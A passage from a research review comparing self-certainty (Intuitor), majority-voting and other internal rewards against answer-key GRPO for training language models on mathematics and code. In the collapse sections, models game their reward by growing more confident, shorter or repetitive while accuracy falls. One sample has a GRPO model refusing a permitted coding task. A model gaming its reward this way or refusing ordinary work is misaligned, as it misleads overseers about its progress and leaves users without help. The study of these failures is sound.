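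They derive the best one-step policy for a self-certainty reward, and it gives more probability to responses with high self-certainty. But training on any reward makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the derivation doesn't show that the model already preferred those responses. Their abstract nevertheless concludes that all such methods sharpen the model's initial distribution. For Intuitor, this is a plausible reading of the experiments, but the derivation doesn't prove it.

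Sharpening may also occur with external rewards. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that RLVR made models more accurate on a single attempt without increasing the share of problems they could solve in many attempts. If so, GRPO with correct answers also mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, although it uses the answer key to determine which responses to favour.

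### Training on one problem at a time

To study sharpening, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, for 100 epochs each. The reward was an entropy measure, the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, rather than self-certainty. In 22 of the runs, training made the model's original greedy answer more likely, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

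Training on one problem can also change the model's answers to others, even though the previous result looks like pure amplification. Again using separate runs, He et al. next trained on six problems for which the highest-scoring response was usually wrong. Each run still corrected the model's answers to the same two problems, which it had not trained on. Both had gone from wrong to right in their own runs, so the model was probably close to solving them already. The researchers also trained with majority voting on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and accuracy on two sets of competition problems still improved.

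When training on wrong answers helps, the benefit presumably comes from something other than the answers, such as a more orderly way of working or finishing. This is consistent with both the view of Zhao and colleagues that the model learns a general habit and the critics' view that it learns no new mathematics.

Another experiment by He and colleagues is harder to explain as sharpening alone. If training only moved a model's answers towards its original majority answer on each problem, the trained model could not beat the untrained model's majority vote. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. After training, its single answers to those problems were right 68.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50.8 per cent for a majority vote among 1,024 answers from the untrained model. However, there is evidence that the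 model had already seen some of the problems before this training.

### Memorised problems and uninformative rewards

That evidence comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave models the first 60 per cent of a problem's text and checked whether they could reproduce the rest exactly. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6 per cent of problems, Qwen2.5-7B for 21.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8 per cent. On AIME 2024, the figures were 20.0, 13.3 and zero per cent. None of the three could complete any problem from a newer benchmark. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Alibaba also acknowledges possible contamination from MATH in its technical report on Qwen2.5-Math.

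Contamination could make a confidence reward in particular look more effective than it is. A model is likely to be both confident and correct when it recalls a solution, so confidence would predict correctness better on memorised problems than on new ones. However, Wu and colleagues didn't retrain Intuitor, and their main tests of memorisation used 7B and 8B models, while Intuitor's headline results come from 1.5B and 3B models.

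Their concern arose from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards and raised its MATH500 accuracy by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. In the first version of the paper, they also reported a gain of 13.8 points from rewarding the answer format alone. If random rewards work nearly as well as an answer key, a gain from rewarding confidence is weak evidence that confidence itself is a useful reward.

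Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which Wu and colleagues illustrate with a limit of 20 per cent. Random rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, and clipping on average pulls the probability back if it moves too far in either direction. A token with probability 0.85 cannot rise by 20 per cent, since that would take it to 1.02, so clipping can only pull its probability up. Tokens the model already strongly favours therefore become more likely without any useful reward.

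Wu and colleagues argue that this helps on MATH500 because the favoured tokens often belong to memorised solutions. When they trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only a reward based on the correct answer produced steady improvement. They compared it with random and deliberately wrong rewards, but did not test self-certainty. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, also cites work that found that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that random rewards produce gains in other model families. It describes the cause as unsettled.

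One of Zhao and colleagues' two replies is their control run, in which random rewards damaged Qwen2.5-3B instead of helping it. The useful information in Intuitor's reward could still be about format, because the model may simply write well-formed responses more confidently.

Their other reply uses results from OLMo, a model whose training data is public. Intuitor raised OLMo's MATH500 score by 7 points, more than twice the standard error of about 3 points for such a difference. OLMo had already been trained to follow instructions, so better formatting is a less likely explanation for the gain than it would be for a base model.

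The gain on OLMo is the best evidence that the gains in mathematics go beyond formatting and memorised Qwen data. OLMo's training data are public and can be checked for contamination, but Zhao and colleagues report no such check. The gain also does not prove that the reward was informative. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised an OLMo-2 checkpoint's score on mathematics problems from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent, even though the training questions were random strings of tokens with an instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning.

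### Low starting scores and the code result

Some of the gains also look larger than they are because Zhao and colleagues tested the untrained models with a chat-style prompt, which base models have not learned to follow. Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K score by 71 points with this prompt, but raised its MMLU-Pro score only from 29.7 to 31.0 per cent with that benchmark's own prompt. The two benchmarks test different skills, but the low scores with the chat prompt were clearly not due to ability alone. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K and both code tests, and the newer Qwen3-14B scored only 48.0 per cent on GSM8K.

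Wu and colleagues found the same problem with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored much lower on MATH500 with the official chat template than without it. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly just recovered the score it already had without the template. A fairer measure of Intuitor's gains would start from each untrained model's score with its best-performing prompt.

On code, low starting scores inflate the gains of both Intuitor and GRPO, so they don't explain why Intuitor did better with the 3B model. One reason may be that the GRPO model sometimes didn't attempt the problem. In the sample outputs from LiveCodeBench, it returned an empty code template for one problem and refused to help with another. Intuitor leads by 6.8 points on this test, so if the GRPO model lost about 7 per cent of the problems in this way, that would account for the whole gap. Zhao and colleagues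 don't report how often such failures occurred.

The CRUXEval-O sample is similarly ambiguous. The function returns an empty string, and both models reach this result. Intuitor's model writes the answer as a pair of quotation marks, as Python requires, while GRPO's model leaves the answer field blank. A strict checker could mark only Intuitor's answer as correct, although the reasoning in both is sound.

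Zhao and colleagues also track the 3B model's answers to one LiveCodeBench problem as it trains on mathematics. The untrained model returned the empty template, and so did the Intuitor model at steps 10 and 20. At step 30 it wrote a plan and an incorrect program. By step 40 it had a correct solution, which tried every way of dividing a row of boxes equally among trucks. Learning to fill in the template explains the change at step 30, but not the correct algorithm ten steps later. This is only one problem, but it supports the authors' argument that the gains come from more than formatting.

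The paper's main explanation is that the model plans in words before it writes code, which could plausibly account for part of the gain. But Intuitor's models also seem less likely to leave the template empty, and the scores don't separate the two effects. Asking the GRPO model to plan before coding, and scoring only responses that contain a program, would help separate them.

Intuitor had no advantage over GRPO on either code test with OLMo, which could already follow instructions. This would make sense if much of the code gain on Qwen came from learning to respond properly to the prompt.

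## Whether the gains last under longer training, on other models and on code

Intuitor's main run lasted only 58 steps. Researchers who trained for longer usually saw accuracy rise and then fall while the reward kept rising, as Zhang and colleagues had found in *No Free Lunch*. Researchers disagree about whether better settings can prevent the fall or only postpone it.

### Longer runs in mathematics

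He et al. ran the broadest comparison, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with five internal rewards: self-certainty, majority voting, two entropy measures and the probability of the whole response. With majority voting, the model at first matched or beat a copy trained on correct answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on competition problems fell.

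The five rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding probability made responses very short, and rewarding either entropy measure made them repetitive. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

The researchers then combined the most stable settings they had found and trained for longer. Accuracy still collapsed near step 1,000, after about four passes over the training data. They don't name the reward used in this run, but it was probably majority voting, since they describe the run in their section on that method. They conclude that the settings can delay collapse but not prevent it.

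Self-certainty is the one reward for which He and colleagues say a KL penalty prevented collapse, and it was stable at every rollout count they tried. However, it improved the model very little in those runs, so they are weak evidence that larger gains would last.

With majority voting as the reward, He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Training was stable on 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose while accuracy fell. They suggest that with few problems the model becomes surer of those particular answers without changing much elsewhere. Its KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, improved accuracy on AIME 2024 without a collapse. They therefore recommend internal rewards for test-time training,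 in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer.

For training at scale, they recommend external checks such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, because these stay equally reliable as the model changes. Their experiment supports this only in part. Qwen3 models solved Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target, and judged their own solutions against written rules. This worked much better than an entropy reward, and the models kept improving. But the judge was still a language model, so the experiment mainly shows that explicit checking can work better than confidence as a reward when checking is easy.

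### Retraining Intuitor

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran Intuitor on three small models. They made one pass through MATH with Intuitor's default KL weight of 0.005. Each step used 64 problems instead of 128, so the pass took 115 steps. The table shows average accuracy (%) over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. For each trained model, it uses the checkpoint that scored highest on the MATH test set.

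| Model | Untrained | Intuitor | Majority voting | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68 | 24.91 | 27.07 | 27.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02 | 34.48 | 35.56 | 36.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 | 43.46 | 43.72 | 43.81 |

At its best, Intuitor achieved 87 and 92 per cent of GRPO's improvement on the two Qwen models, but only 8 per cent on Llama. Majority voting did better than Intuitor on all three.

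These gains disappeared with longer training. Between steps 30 and 80, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on the MATH test set fell from 73.43 per cent to zero. Llama's accuracy also fell to zero.

The decline was milder elsewhere in the paper. In one comparison, Intuitor fell from a peak of 69.7 per cent to 62.7 by the end of training, and the researchers don't explain why the declines differ. Cut-off answers may account for part of the zero. The limit during training was 3,072 tokens, and in a sample response from a late checkpoint, the model took 3,641 tokens to reach a wrong answer because it checked the same divisors repeatedly.

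The Llama result conflicts with the Intuitor paper. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems and reported steady improvement throughout, with a gain of 4 points on MATH500. When Lu and colleagues retrained it, the best checkpoint gained 0.3 points. The learning rate may be one reason, since Lu and colleagues used a peak of $3\times10^{-6}$, which had proved too high for the original team's 7B model.

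### How rising confidence can help and then hurt

Lu and colleagues also built a small example in which this rise and fall must happen. It uses the same kind of update as Intuitor, which the entropy proof in *No Free Lunch* does not.

Suppose the first token of a response is B, C or W, and the response is correct only if it is C. The untrained model chooses these tokens with probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The text that follows adds 0, 1 or 2 respectively to the response's self-certainty. Training then changes the probabilities according to

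$$p_\theta(b)=\frac{p_0(b)\,e^{d_b\theta}}{\sum_{c}p_0(c)\,e^{d_c\theta}}$$

where $p_0(b)$ is the starting probability of token $b$, $d_b$ is the amount it adds to self-certainty, and $\theta$ starts at zero and grows as training continues.

| $\theta$ | B (wrong) | C (right) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

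At first C starts to displace B because it leads to more confident text. But W leads to even more confident text and eventually displaces C. The chance of a correct answer rises from 19 to 52 per cent and then falls towards zero, while average self-certainty keeps rising.

The model ends up with the answer it originally considered least likely, which is the opposite of sharpening. The example proves only that this failure is possible, and it leaves out the KL penalty, which would limit how far the probabilities could move.

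### Selective Internal Feedback and other repairs

Lu and colleagues proposed a repair, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), because a few extremely certain tokens can raise a response's average enough for it to score well. When they rewarded only the most certain tenth of each response's tokens, accuracy rose quickly and later dropped sharply. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain. SIF therefore rewards a response only if it is more confident than competing responses across most of the range from least to most certain tokens.

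The model writes eight responses to each problem, and SIF sets aside any shorter than 550 tokens. It sorts the tokens of each remaining response from most to least certain, places ten evenly spaced windows of 100 tokens along this ranking, and averages the self-certainty in each window. It compares the responses in pairs, and one beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. A response that beats at least three-quarters of the others receives a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages as usual. Unlike Intuitor, SIF skips a problem if no response receives a reward of 1.

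SIF's final checkpoints averaged 26.17 per cent on Llama, 39.19 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 45.29 on Qwen3-1.7B, each higher than Intuitor's best on the same model. SIF also beat GRPO with correct answers on both Qwen models, but on Llama it did worse than both GRPO and majority voting.

It also kept more of its gains. Between the middle and final checkpoints, the accuracy of its training responses fell from 75.2 to 71.1 per cent, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6 to 24.6. Simpler changes didn't achieve this. When the two responses with the highest average self-certainty were given a reward of 1, accuracy on the MATH test set peaked at 75.9 per cent but ended at 6.1. Randomly discarding 40 per cent of Intuitor's responses left final accuracy at 15.1.

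It is still uncertain whether SIF would hold up under longer training. Its MATH runs lasted only 115 steps, while the most stable run by He and colleagues did not collapse until about step 1,000. SIF has been tested only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, and not on code. As configured, it is also unsuitable for tasks with short responses because of its 550-token minimum.

Researchers proposed several other fixes in 2026. Vigor replaces self-certainty with a gradient-based reward, which favours responses that would change the model's parameters least if it were trained on them. In tests by Lu and colleagues, Vigor's scores declined less than Intuitor's, but its best Llama checkpoint averaged 21.60 per cent, below the untrained model. They also cite PRISM, a framework for training without verifiable rewards, and a method that combines several internal rewards to avoid collapse.

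### Training directly on code

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results on code. Zhao and Song also worked on Intuitor. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning examples, on 6,753 programming problems with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They compared four confidence rewards, including self-certainty, with GRPO using test-case rewards.

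GRPO reached 15.4 per cent on LiveCodeBench at step 100. Training with self-certainty peaked at 15.2 per cent around step 50 and fell to 9.3 per cent by step 200. With the confidence rewards, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while GRPO's remained at about 5,300. The model had learned to raise its confidence by writing shorter responses, and lost much of its reasoning.

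Self-certainty also became a worse indicator of correctness. After 105 steps, the model was more confident in both its correct and incorrect programs, and self-certainty separated them less well than it did in the GRPO model. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH500 after Intuitor training.

Jin and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the decline:

- **Test-time training.** Training on the 279 LiveCodeBench test problems themselves delayed the shortening until about step 70, but accuracy under self-certainty still fell from 16 to 10 per cent. Small datasets are therefore not always safe, although this one was larger than the sets of 128 or fewer on which majority voting had been stable.
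- **Temperature**, which controls how random the sampling is. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 increased the peak to 15.8 per cent, but accuracy still ended at 11.0. Lowering it to 0.8 gave a peak of 15.1 and 12.8 at step 100.
- **Rollout count.** Runs with 8 and 12 rollouts finished at 14.6 and 14.2 per cent. They lasted only 80 and 70 steps, however, so they don't show that fewer rollouts prevent a later collapse.
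- **KL penalty.** With a weight of 0.005, accuracy was 13.0 per cent at step 80 and responses had shrunk to about 1,460 tokens. The penalty slowed the decline without stopping it.

The abstract describes collapse as inevitable, but one result in the appendix doesn't fit that description. On Qwen3-4B, self-certainty reached 41.5 per cent on the main version of LiveCodeBench, against 34.6 for GRPO, and stayed ahead to the end of the 105-step run. On a newer set of problems, the two scored almost the same, at 26.3 and 26.5 per cent. Jin and colleagues suggest that larger models can make better use of confidence rewards, but size can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO was well ahead on a 7B coding model. He and colleagues also found that, under majority voting, Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the smaller 1.7B version.

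In a run of the 1.5B model that allowed longer responses, training with random rewards gave a score of 15.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.5 for the best of the four confidence rewards and 18.5 for GRPO. This result is worse for confidence rewards than the decline is.

Jin and colleagues trained on code itself, so their results don't directly refute the claim that Intuitor's training on mathematics transfers to code. Their model also already wrote long chains of reasoning, so it had less to gain than Qwen2.5-3B from learning to plan or to follow the answer format. Their main runs used no KL penalty, and Intuitor's own gain on LiveCodeBench had disappeared without one.

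The Intuitor run on Codeforces problems is a closer comparison, and it improved LiveCodeBench scores. It lasted 50 steps of 64 problems each. Jin and colleagues also used 64 problems per step, and their self-certainty run peaked at about step 50. The two results are compatible because the Codeforces run may have ended before a decline began.

### Intuitor as a warm-up

If the early gains are real but temporary, Intuitor might still be useful as preparation for training that rewards correct answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through MATH with Intuitor and a second with GRPO. The model scored 67.2 per cent on MATH500, compared with 64.4 after two passes of GRPO. On GSM8K the scores were 83.8 and 83.4. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Intuitor makes the model's reasoning more coherent, so that GRPO can more easily identify and reinforce correct solutions.

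Jin and colleagues found no significant benefit on code from training with self-certainty before GRPO. They took checkpoints from the self-certainty run and trained each for 40 more steps with GRPO. The checkpoint from step 50 reached 15.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench, against 15.4 for GRPO from scratch. Those from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5 and 12.0, so too long a warm-up harmed the model in a way that 40 steps of GRPO couldn't reverse.

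The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 2.8-point advantage on MATH500 is 14 problems out of 500, which could be due to chance in a single pair of runs. The code result also doesn't clearly show a saving in test cases. The self-certainty model had already scored about 15.2 per cent at step 50, so the next 40 steps of GRPO added nothing measurable. A warm-up may help a base model that still has to learn the answer format more than one that already reasons at length, but neither study tested this.

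### Knowing when to stop

The best defence of Intuitor is that it works in short, carefully tuned runs with a KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes through MATH, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. They also showed that a lower learning rate could stabilise a larger model. But Lu and colleagues used the same KL weight and saw accuracy fall to zero within one pass. Jin and colleagues saw a decline even at the lower learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$. The right settings evidently depend on the model and the data.

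The best time to stop training also varies. Accuracy peaked around step 20 for Qwen2.5-3B in *No Free Lunch*, at step 30 for Qwen3-1.7B and around step 50 in the code study. The reward can't be used to find the peak, because it keeps rising afterwards. Lu and colleagues selected Intuitor's best checkpoints using the correct answers to the MATH test problems, so even the Intuitor scores in their table depended on labels.

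In mathematics, 200 labelled problems are enough to notice a collapse early, because at 70 per cent accuracy they give a standard error of about 3 points. Training on MATH with GRPO needs 7,500 answers.

Deciding when to stop training is harder without labels. Policy entropy and response length are possible warning signs. Qwen3-1.7B's entropy, for example, fell from 0.096 to 0.028 as its accuracy disappeared. But a safe level for one model may not suit another, and collapse can make responses longer or shorter. He and colleagues propose predicting how much a model would gain from RLVR by counting how many steps it trains on majority voting before its reward accuracy drops below 1 per cent. They say this needs no labels, but they define reward accuracy as agreement with the rewards that correct answers would give, so measuring it requires those answers.

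Another option is to use a few labels during training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen3 models with majority voting, and all three improved and then deteriorated. When the researchers excluded problems with wrong majority answers, training remained stable, which suggests that those answers caused the collapse. Their method, CARE, obtains correct answers for 20 per cent of the training samples. A small classifier predicts which majority answers are reliable, and CARE trains on those. For the others, a second classifier estimates how much the correct answer would change the advantages. CARE requests answers where the expected change is largest and drops the remaining doubtful problems. The paper reports that CARE consistently beat majority voting alone and came much closer to the results of training with every label.

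Both a labelled test set and CARE require someone who can provide correct answers. That is reasonable for school mathematics, where Intuitor mainly saves labelling costs. It is a more serious limitation when training models whose work people can no longer easily evaluate, which is the use Zhao and colleagues envision, because a collapse could go unnoticed.
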